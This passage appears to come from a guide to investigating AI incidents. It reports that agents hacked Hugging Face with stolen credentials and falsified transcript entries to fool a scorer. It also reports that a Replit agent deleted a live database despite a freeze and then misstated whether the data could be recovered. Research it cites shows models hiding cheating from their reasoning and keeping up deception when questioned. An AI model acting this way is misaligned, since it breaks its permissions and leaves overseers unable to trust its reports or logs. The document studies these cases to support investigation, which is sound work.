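Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI gave no further detail in that statement. The company had not published the findings of its investigation, nor had it said publicly which policies the three broke, what information was involved, who received it or whether the same grounds applied to each of them. A company may have legal and privacy reasons for keeping personnel matters quiet, so the lack of detail does not show that OpenAI's case is weak. The three have disclosed more, but they chose what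 to disclose, and they have reputations to defend.

The accounts conflict on two points that documents could settle. The first is whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI says, or still taking shape, as the three say. Dated versions of the policies, and any approvals the three received, would show which account is more accurate, although the two sides may have different policies in mind. The second is Korbak's communication with METR. If OpenAI gave it as the reason in the dismissal meeting, notes from that meeting might confirm it. The three may also have broken a written rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of who they were. Only a comparison with how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rule would reveal that.

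The dispute mainly affects future witnesses and does not directly undermine what METR and OpenAI reported in August. The three write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The three are not neutral, but staff who believe that talking to METR cost Korbak his job will be more guarded whether or not it did. Clear written rules on what employees may tell outside investigators, which the three asked for, would help whichever account is true.

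They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company, with protocols for employee discussions, disputes and publication. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being compelled, but agrees that the programme falls far short of what was promised.

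### What logs could and could not settle at Cruise

The Cruise robotaxi collision of 2 October 2023 shows which questions investigators need witnesses to answer. That night in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

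The vehicle's records were enough to explain the car's error without any employee's recollection, and no recollection could have overturned that explanation. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car responded by pulling out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor knock from the side but was disastrous with a person under the car.

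It was much harder to establish what Cruise had told regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also working for Cruise, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met the department and the federal road safety regulator on 3 October. Staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing that part of the footage. So Cruise could have played the whole video while the officials honestly reported that they had not seen the dragging.

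Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission does not directly contradict the law firm, because it concerned a written report that left out the dragging, not the video meetings. But it is a reason for caution about findings on intent from an investigator the company has hired.

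### How air-accident investigators protect statements

Aviation investigators have dealt with reluctant witnesses for decades. They work under international rules set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which is maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries should keep the safety investigation separate from any judicial one. They must also not release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones.

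Annex 13 limits the disclosure of witness statements on the reasoning that pilots will not make admissions they expect to see quoted in court. These limits may deprive injured people of evidence they could have used, so Annex 13 has a balancing test rather than an absolute bar.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually publishes its interview records along with the other factual material in a case. US law bars anyone from using the board's report, including its conclusions on probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection, and the board releases only transcripts of the relevant parts. A witness may bring a representative to an interview, and the board can subpoena anyone who will not cooperate.

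The NTSB also depends on companies for expertise, as METR did. It invites airlines and manufacturers to join its fact-finding as "parties" because nobody else knows their equipment as well. But it bars them from sending lawyers or insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. The research institute RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies* that parties are often future defendants in lawsuits over the same crash, so some conflict of interest remains. Manufacturers have less power over the investigation than OpenAI had. They cannot decide which dates the NTSB examines or delete passages from its report, and the board will investigate the next crash whether or not they liked the last report.

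### What AI law provides

No equivalent body investigates AI incidents. Platformer pointed out after the August reports that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. Existing AI laws mostly require companies to report certain incidents to an authority. The table lists the reporting duties that Sidhu and colleagues describe, New York's 72-hour deadline, and when the laws apply.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
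|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Written to apply from August 2026, but see below |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with an advanced model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Took effect in January 2026 |
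| New York, RAISE Act | The same, by California's definition | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 has little to apply to. It also bars a company from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities, a rule that investigators elsewhere might find useful. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

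It is doubtful whether California's law would have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four categories involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. This category might apply, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that was an attempt to escape monitoring. Any report the law does require goes to the state and is exempt from public-records requests.

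SB 53 helps witnesses more directly. It protects employees of advanced-model developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not prevent these disclosures by contract, including through a confidentiality agreement. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

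The EU's whistleblower directive goes further because it can protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules.

Both regimes were written for people who report wrongdoing, but much of what an investigator needs is routine information, such as how a dataset was put together or what an alert looked like on the night of the incident. SB 53 does not list private research groups like METR among the protected recipients, so an engineer who answers their routine questions depends mainly on the employer's policies and permission.

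## Checking the logs and the model's own account

When witnesses disagree or cannot speak, investigators usually turn to records. A command log does not depend on anyone's memory or candour, and it can often settle whether an instruction existed or which of two events came first. But people decide what to log and which parts to hand over, and in an AI incident the system under investigation may have been able to alter the files. Investigators of AI incidents also have unusual evidence in the reasoning a model wrote as it worked and the answers it gives when asked afterwards what it did.

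### Provenance, completeness and integrity

A record's provenance is which program wrote it, when, and who has handled it since. A record is complete if it covers everything relevant that happened, and it has integrity if nobody has improperly changed it. A record can have one of these properties without the others; for example, a company can hand over an unaltered log that omits half the events.

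In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems running the board, so they could have altered messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators think this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do so and none of the attempts the investigators saw to edit or delete messages had succeeded. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on the company's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts.

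The names on the board were another problem, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Only 429 messages had signatures by the end of that day, so the investigators could not use them to tell who wrote the rest. They instead matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and found that a name usually did refer to the same agent throughout.

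Times matter because a cause has to come before its effect. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to predict because they had close neighbours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the estimates.

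This is accurate enough to establish the main stages of the attack, but less reliable for establishing which of two agents had an idea first. In one case, an entry thought to be falsified appeared to predate the message board. The investigators concluded that the estimated time or the order of the transcript was probably wrong, or that the entry was not falsified.

Once investigators have a file, they can guard against undetected changes by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. They can't use the hash to find out what happened to the file earlier.

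An investigation also depends on which records the company kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, including the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. They also recommend keeping a change log for each version. In the invented case of the dental clinics, that log would show what the disputed training update altered.

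These records can expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. An investigator should therefore usually ask the company to stop deleting records before starting interviews, which can wait a few days.

### Measuring how much is missing

On their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts and did not know what share of the attack these covered. They used the message board to check, since a complete set of transcripts should include every message's author. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out fragments of files, and searched the transcripts for each author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the author for only three of these.

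That is 20%, but 15 messages is a small sample. A standard way to allow for chance is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share observed, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 15, the interval is about 7% to 45%. The investigators could not tell from this result whether they had 10% or 40% of the relevant activity, but they had strong evidence that it was less than half.

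The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the search missed no authors, but when OpenAI later searched more carefully for the same 15 messages, it found six authors, which doubled the estimate to 40%. OpenAI also ran a larger test. From 2,000 random messages, it picked out around 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face and traced 25% of them to the 285 transcripts. After allowing for authors the search had missed, the true figure was roughly 30%. With 300 messages, the sampling error is only about five percentage points either way, so missed authors become as much of a concern as sample size.

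On 3 August, Wijk and colleagues asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted this offer because assembling all the data would take substantial extra time. The test later showed how large the gaps were, which led to the third visit.

The new transcripts brought the total to about 1,300, and the investigators repeated the test with 100 fresh messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, which gives a range of about 86% to 97% by the same formula. They could identify only the agent for six more, and they found no author for the last one. Most of these gaps arose because a transcript stopped early or a reset had returned an agent's computer to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of its record. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity,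 and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

Coverage of 90% is very good if the missing 10% resembles the rest, but it may not. The resets came in waves, and Wijk and colleagues saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with falsifying records had triggered some of them. If so, the gaps are more likely to fall in the activity an investigator would most want to see.

The test also measures completeness only against the board, so its sample could not include messages that agents sent through other channels, such as an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through its package store, and the investigators' own searches suggested that the channels elsewhere were minor.

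### How a keyword search can distort the cause

Even a large set of transcripts can mislead if someone chose it by searching for signs of the harm. Suppose the dental clinics' supplier has records of 1,000 clean-up jobs, 900 by the new version of the agent and 100 by the old one. An investigator searches for jobs in which the agent tried to delete a live database and finds ten, nine by the new version and one by the old. Both versions therefore made the attempt in 1% of their jobs, but someone who saw only those ten transcripts could take them as strong support for the dismissed engineer, who blames the training change.

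| Version of the agent | Jobs | Attempts to delete live data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Old | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The two versions made such attempts at the same rate. The new one dominates the search results because it ran most of the jobs. The old version made only one attempt, so the full table can't rule out a real difference, but it removes the reason for suspecting one. The search left out the 990 uneventful jobs, which are needed to tell whether a factor caused the attempts or was just common across all jobs.

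OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts in this way. In that set, almost any trait that most of OpenAI's agents shared would have looked like a cause of the attack. OpenAI could do better in its own analysis because it also had the other runs, which let it compare agents that joined the message board with agents that did not. It found, for instance, that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join.

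The larger set reduced this bias but introduced another, because Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board. They could compare board users who attacked Hugging Face with board users who did not, but could not say how often agents attacked without ever finding the board. The transcripts are good evidence that the board was a cause of the attacks, because they show agents picking up stolen credentials and working methods from it and then using them. But this evidence comes from following those agents step by step, not from comparing them with agents that had no board.

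Keyword searches also tend to miss the start of a practice, because the earliest participants may not have used the terms that later became standard. For example, the agent that first set up signed messages was missing from the 285 transcripts, so an investigator who traced the practice through them would have credited one of its imitators.

It helps to get the search terms in writing and to ask for a second set of transcripts drawn at random from all runs in the same period. Even a few hundred random transcripts from OpenAI's tens of thousands of runs would have given the investigators a rough comparison group.

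### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) contained commands or results that the agent had falsified. The agents wrongly expected a stricter scorer and were preparing to fool it, and dozens of them developed or tested ways to do this. Human investigators later received the same transcripts.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". No one would draw a wrong conclusion about the attack from that. A more careful falsification could hide what an agent had done to Hugging Face or make another agent look responsible.

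The investigators thought larger falsification was unlikely. They had searched for subtler cases and for agents that falsified many entries, and found none. They also argued that tampering without leaving a trace would take much more skill than these experiments showed, and that they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill as well. Preparing a falsification left traces in the transcript. They also saw no messages on the board announcing a greater success, although they did not search for those thoroughly.

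The argument from missing middle steps is reasonable for the period the investigators studied, because the agents developed their methods in the open, reported failures as well as successes, and improved over several days. It is weaker for an agent working alone, and it does not cover the days after 13 July, when agents got much deeper into OpenAI's systems. The search also missed falsifications by the agent that had started the message board, even though the investigators knew about them from other work. They concluded that the true share was probably somewhat above 7% and that they could not rule out more serious cases, since successful tampering might be undetectable by design.

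OpenAI's technical report, however, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a separate log that the agents never reached, or perhaps OpenAI's review missed the cases that the outsiders found. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what its monitors recorded at the same moments as a few of the 96 entries. Until it does, an investigator should not assume that a cleaner copy exists.

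Falsified log entries damage an account of what an agent did more than an account of why it did it, provided the agent's reasoning is intact. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had doctored their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence that any had. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, which is a good reason to take that reasoning seriously.

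### What a chain of thought discloses

A model writes its chain of thought during the event, so hindsight cannot have coloured it, but it may still omit what actually drove the model. Researchers have mostly tested for this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, such as a pattern to which answers were labelled correct. The features systematically swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

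Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended this to reasoning models in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer left in the question's hidden data. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they treated the hint as the influence and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but in most set-ups they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

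Those models are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models and compared their private reasoning with the answers shown to the user. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, the reasoning and the answer diverged, typically because only the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from about 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. The 10,506 cases were identified from the final answer alone, so they probably include some in which the model would have made the same mistake without a hint. Even so, the result gives investigators a strong reason to insist on seeing the full reasoning as well as the reply the customer saw.

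Neither study closely resembles a long incident. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without reasoning about it, so its written reasoning may play little part in the answer. Breaking into a company over many hours without writing down a plan is much harder. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to complete without it, and their experiments with models of that time supported this.

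The transcripts in the Hugging Face case fit that argument. OpenAI describes its models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. When an agent writes out a plan and then follows it, the transcript is good evidence of what it was trying to do. When a motive doesn't appear in the transcript, that is weaker evidence that the agent lacked it. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and faint signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, but the hint experiments suggest that a model can act on a consideration it never writes down.

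Training affects how far investigators can trust a model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which a model under strong pressure to avoid reasoning about cheating learned to hide that reasoning and kept cheating. OpenAI says it tries not to train on chains of thought. An investigator should ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the reasoning of the specific model involved, and get the answer in writing. Work reviewed in *Lie to Me* also found that model families differ sharply in how much of the relevant reasoning they write down, so a good result for one model is poor evidence about another.

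Even candid reasoning may be hard to read. Agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in compressed jargon, and Wijk and colleagues say in several places that they do not know what a phrase meant.

### Asking the model afterwards

When an investigator asks a model why it did something, the answer comes from a new calculation. A model in a fresh session generally has no memory of the event. In the original session it can reread the transcript, but some products remove earlier reasoning from the model's input, so it may have to infer its reasons from its actions. An investigator needs to know what text was in the model's input before giving weight to its answer.

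Experiments suggest that models are poor at describing how they reached a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

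A later Anthropic study, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's earlier reply and asked whether the model had intended it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also altered the model's earlier internal activity to represent that word, the model more often accepted it as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Because the answer changed with the internal activity, this suggests that models have some access to their past internal states. But Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable, and an honest model could still give a false account.

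Models seem to do better at describing their general habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, or to write insecure code, without describing the behaviour to them. When asked, the models tended to describe their attitude to risk or their code accurately. In the dental case, asking the new version of the agent how readily it acts without approval might therefore be more useful than asking why it deleted that database, though the answer would still be only a lead to investigate.

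A model can also stick to a false story. At Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models goals that conflicted with their developers' and then questioned them about what they had done. When OpenAI's o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke scheming, so the figure is little guide to how often models scheme in ordinary use. It does show that a model's answers may stay consistent under repeated questioning and still be false.

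The Replit incident of July 2025 shows how an investigator can use a model's own account. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored his instructions. It also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

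Some of the agent's statements were easier to check than others. Lemkin's instructions and the deletion were on record, so the agent's account of them was true but added little. Its claim about recovery was easy to test and was wrong. "Panicked" describes a human state that no log could confirm, and it is the least useful part of the confession even though it is the only part that offers a cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said that the agent had lacked access to the company's internal documentation. This suggests that the agent did not know about Replit's backups and produced a plausible answer anyway, which would explain the false claim about recovery without supposing that the agent was lying.

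The false statement could have done further damage. If the customer had accepted it, they might have rebuilt the database by hand or overwritten the copy that could have restored it. People responding to an incident should test, preferably on a copy, anything a model tells them about recovery before acting on it.

An investigator can learn more from a model by asking for claims that can be checked. In the dental case, if the model's account is true, the log should contain an instruction about "keep" labels from before the deletion, and the live database should have had no label. A complete log without the instruction would disprove the account. Finding the instruction would make the account possible, but only a rerun without it would show whether it caused the deletion.

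### When AI reads the evidence

No human team could have read the Hugging Face transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a million tokens is roughly the length of several novels. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model whose own actions were under investigation.

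The investigators found many ordinary mistakes in the analysis. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A first search for deception missed the falsified entries, which the investigators found only when they followed up its results late in their work. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, at least four of which were false alarms.

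Other errors had a consistent slant. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one incident, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The attacker had approval from the message board, where the other agents were taking part in the same attack. A second analysis agent, reviewing the first one's work, cited that approval when it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh.

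The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might make Sol more inclined to collude. There is no evidence that this happened, and sympathy with the text it was reading would explain the slant equally well. Either cause would affect the findings in a similar way, by making the attackers look better than they were.

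The results also depended on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would be misled about how firm it was. Sol could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer directly, so the investigators sensibly merged the two into one category.

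Investigators can measure how many cases an AI analyst misses by planting some with known answers among the real transcripts. They can also have people read a random sample of the transcripts it rejected. If a person reads 100 rejected transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate among the rest could still be as high as about 3%, or nearly 40 transcripts in a set of 1,300. The check therefore does little to rule out very rare behaviour, which matters when a single agent could have caused the incident, for example by stealing a password.

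A second model, preferably from another developer, can repeat the work so that people can concentrate on where the results differ. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises. Using a second model would do more to address the conflict of interest than to catch ordinary errors, since models trained on similar text may misread the same passage in the same way.

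Some checks do not depend on trusting any model. Wijk and colleagues required their analysis agents to point to the specific entries behind each claim, which let a person look them up. They also compared the estimated times with 20 exact times from OpenAI, which the analysis agents had no control over. The investigators read some of the material themselves, including many board messages and parts of many transcripts, though the analysis agents had usually chosen which parts.

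Some of the report's findings are therefore more secure than others. The size of the message board and the dates of the main events rest on data that other people could recount. The quoted passages are fairly safe evidence that an agent wrote those words, although a model selected most of them. The counts of agents' motives depend heavily on Sol's judgement. So does any claim that something never happened, such as that no agent alerted a human, because a person can check the cases a search returns far more easily than the ones it misses.

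## Analysis of competing hypotheses

Records can show what an agent did, but an investigator still has to choose between explanations for it. Most people start with the explanation they think is most likely and look for evidence that fits it. They usually find plenty, because most evidence about an incident fits several explanations. In the dental case, the log would show the same deletion whether the cause was the training change or the missing label.

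Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to prevent this mistake. He described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book for intelligence analysts. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like it, and ACH became one of the best known. Heuer called it "surprisingly effective", but later experiments have mostly failed to show that it makes people more accurate.

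### The eight steps

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a table, the matrix, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each explanation.
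4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and take out evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Rank the explanations by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the leading one.
8. Say what future observations would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

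The third step differs most from what people do naturally. An investigator compares each piece of evidence with every explanation before moving on to the next piece. This shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one explanation than under another. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have.

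In the fifth step, the investigator counts the evidence against each explanation and largely ignores the evidence for it. The explanation with the fewest pieces of evidence against it ranks first. Heuer argues that anyone can list many facts that fit a favoured explanation, whereas one solid fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. He calls the count a rough ranking and insists that the analyst make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

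The matrix should record testimony as the fact that someone made a statement, without assuming the statement is true. Heuer's worked example is about whether Iraq would retaliate for the United States' 1993 bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement gets the same mark under every hypothesis, because he might have said the same thing whatever he planned. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is diagnostic, because it would be more likely if Iraq were preparing to retaliate.

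The same test applies to a company's statement after an AI incident. In the dental case, the supplier would probably blame the access token whether or not its training had made the model reckless, so its statement should barely change the ranking of the hypotheses. An internal message attributing the incident to the training would be more diagnostic, because the supplier would have had little reason to write it if it were false.

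### A matrix for the Hugging Face attack

There are at least four possible explanations of why hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They may have wanted answers to their tasks, or information about the scorer. They may have been obeying other agents. Or they may have wanted more credentials and computers in case these proved useful. An agent can have several of these motives, but ACH requires hypotheses that exclude one another. Each hypothesis in the matrix therefore names a different motive as the main one for most of the agents.

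The best data come from the analysis by Wijk and colleagues, in which an AI model tagged 100 agents that joined on 11 July. An agent could have several tags, and the researchers did not inspect them closely. The model tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, 66 as wanting infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. It tagged 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, 25 as hoping to reset the program they were supposed to break into, and 21 as helping their peers.

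These seven counts add up to 367, an average of about 3.7 tags per agent. The two most common tags applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 agents had both.

The matrix below shows one reasonable set of ratings. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, a minus means it counts against the explanation, and a double minus means it counts strongly against it.

| Evidence | Answers | Scorer | Obedience | General access |
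|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the scorer: 97 of 100 agents | + | + | + | − |
| Interest in solutions or other agents' records: 89 | + | + | + | − |
| Interest in infrastructure or credentials: 66 | + | + | + | + |
| Assignment or division of labour: 25 | + | + | − | + |
| Agents could already work out the flags | − − | + | + | + |
| **Marks against** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

None of the four tags helps separate the first two explanations. An agent that wanted answers would still think about the program that scores them. An agent that wanted to understand the scorer would look for other agents' records, which might show how the scorer had marked earlier attempts. Either agent would need credentials to get in.

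The tags are slightly stronger evidence against the other two explanations. An agent that wanted access for its own sake had less reason to mention the test. Three-quarters of the agents showed no sign that another agent had given them the job, which makes it less likely that most of them were obeying another agent.

The last row distinguishes between the hypotheses much better. Agents had worked out how to calculate the flags well before the mass attack of 11 July, and one had confirmed the method against a real flag from its target. Agents that mainly wanted flags would have had no reason to break into another company to find them.

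### Rewording the explanations and testing the ranking

Heuer's fourth step matters here because "answers" can mean either the flag itself or a working solution that uses the intended weakness. The last row rules out only the flag as the main motive. An agent that expected the scorer to check its method could still have wanted a working solution to copy.

The "answers" column should therefore be split between agents whose tasks could be solved and agents whose tasks were impossible. Many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, which is evidence against the hypothesis that they were searching for genuine solutions, but this doesn't apply to agents with solvable tasks. After the split, that hypothesis has only modest evidence against it and remains a serious rival to the scorer hypothesis.

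That fits the estimate by Wijk and colleagues that about 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. Adding this estimate to the matrix as another row would be a mistake, because the same AI model produced it from the same transcripts as the tags, and because it is itself an answer to the question the matrix is supposed to answer. The estimate also suggests that no single explanation covers all the agents. Using the matrix to identify the majority's main motive can't rule out the other motives.

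If the investigator removes all four tags at the sixth step because nobody checked them, only the two marks against the flags remain, and the scorer explanation ties with obedience and general access. The case against the original "answers" explanation is therefore strong, but the case for the scorer over the other two depends on an AI model's unchecked reading of the transcripts.

The obedience explanation therefore deserves a closer look. Wijk and colleagues report that, in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. Because they were trained in teamwork, agents might also have acted on one another's requests without writing that they were obeying. But even if "obedience" includes helping peers, the two tags together cover at most 46 of the 100 agents.

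The last row also assumes that the agents really expected the scorer to check how they had found the flag. If they hadn't, they could have submitted the flags and stopped. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of this expectation than their stated motives. They described an agent that had seen its calculated flag as "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent that only wanted the answer would be unlikely to avoid seeing it.

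Finally, the 100 agents joined an attack that others had begun. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started on 9 July, when the agent that had founded the message board found a restricted dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The founder thought the records might be useful and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Its motive could have differed from that of the agents that joined two days later, and may matter more than theirs to an investigator looking for a but-for cause.

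### Entering deception as a hypothesis

Heuer warns against dropping the possibility of deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. He treats deception as unproven rather than disproved, and keeps it on the list of hypotheses at least until a systematic search has found nothing. He also suggests noting how easily someone could have faked or hidden each piece of evidence, and who had an incentive to do so. In the sixth step, the analyst takes the deceiver's point of view and considers motive, opportunity, means, and what the deceiver stood to gain or lose.

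Almost any evidence fits the hypothesis "this source is deceiving us." If a company's logs support its story, the company may have edited them, and if they don't, it may have been careless in covering up. An analyst following Heuer's rule, which is to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, would therefore choose this one even if it were false. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify who is deceiving whom, about what, and what they would have had to do.

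In the dental case, "the company is lying" is too vague to test. A more specific hypothesis is that the company knew before the deletion that the new model skipped confirmations, and is blaming the token to protect its product. If so, there should be warnings from before the deletion, perhaps in the company's bug reports. The rival hypothesis is that the training change caused the deletion attempt but the company doesn't know it. The company's public statement fits both hypotheses, so it can't help decide between them. A warning that managers had read would be strong evidence against the rival hypothesis. A bug record with no warnings would count against concealment, but only if the investigator has good reason to think the record is complete.

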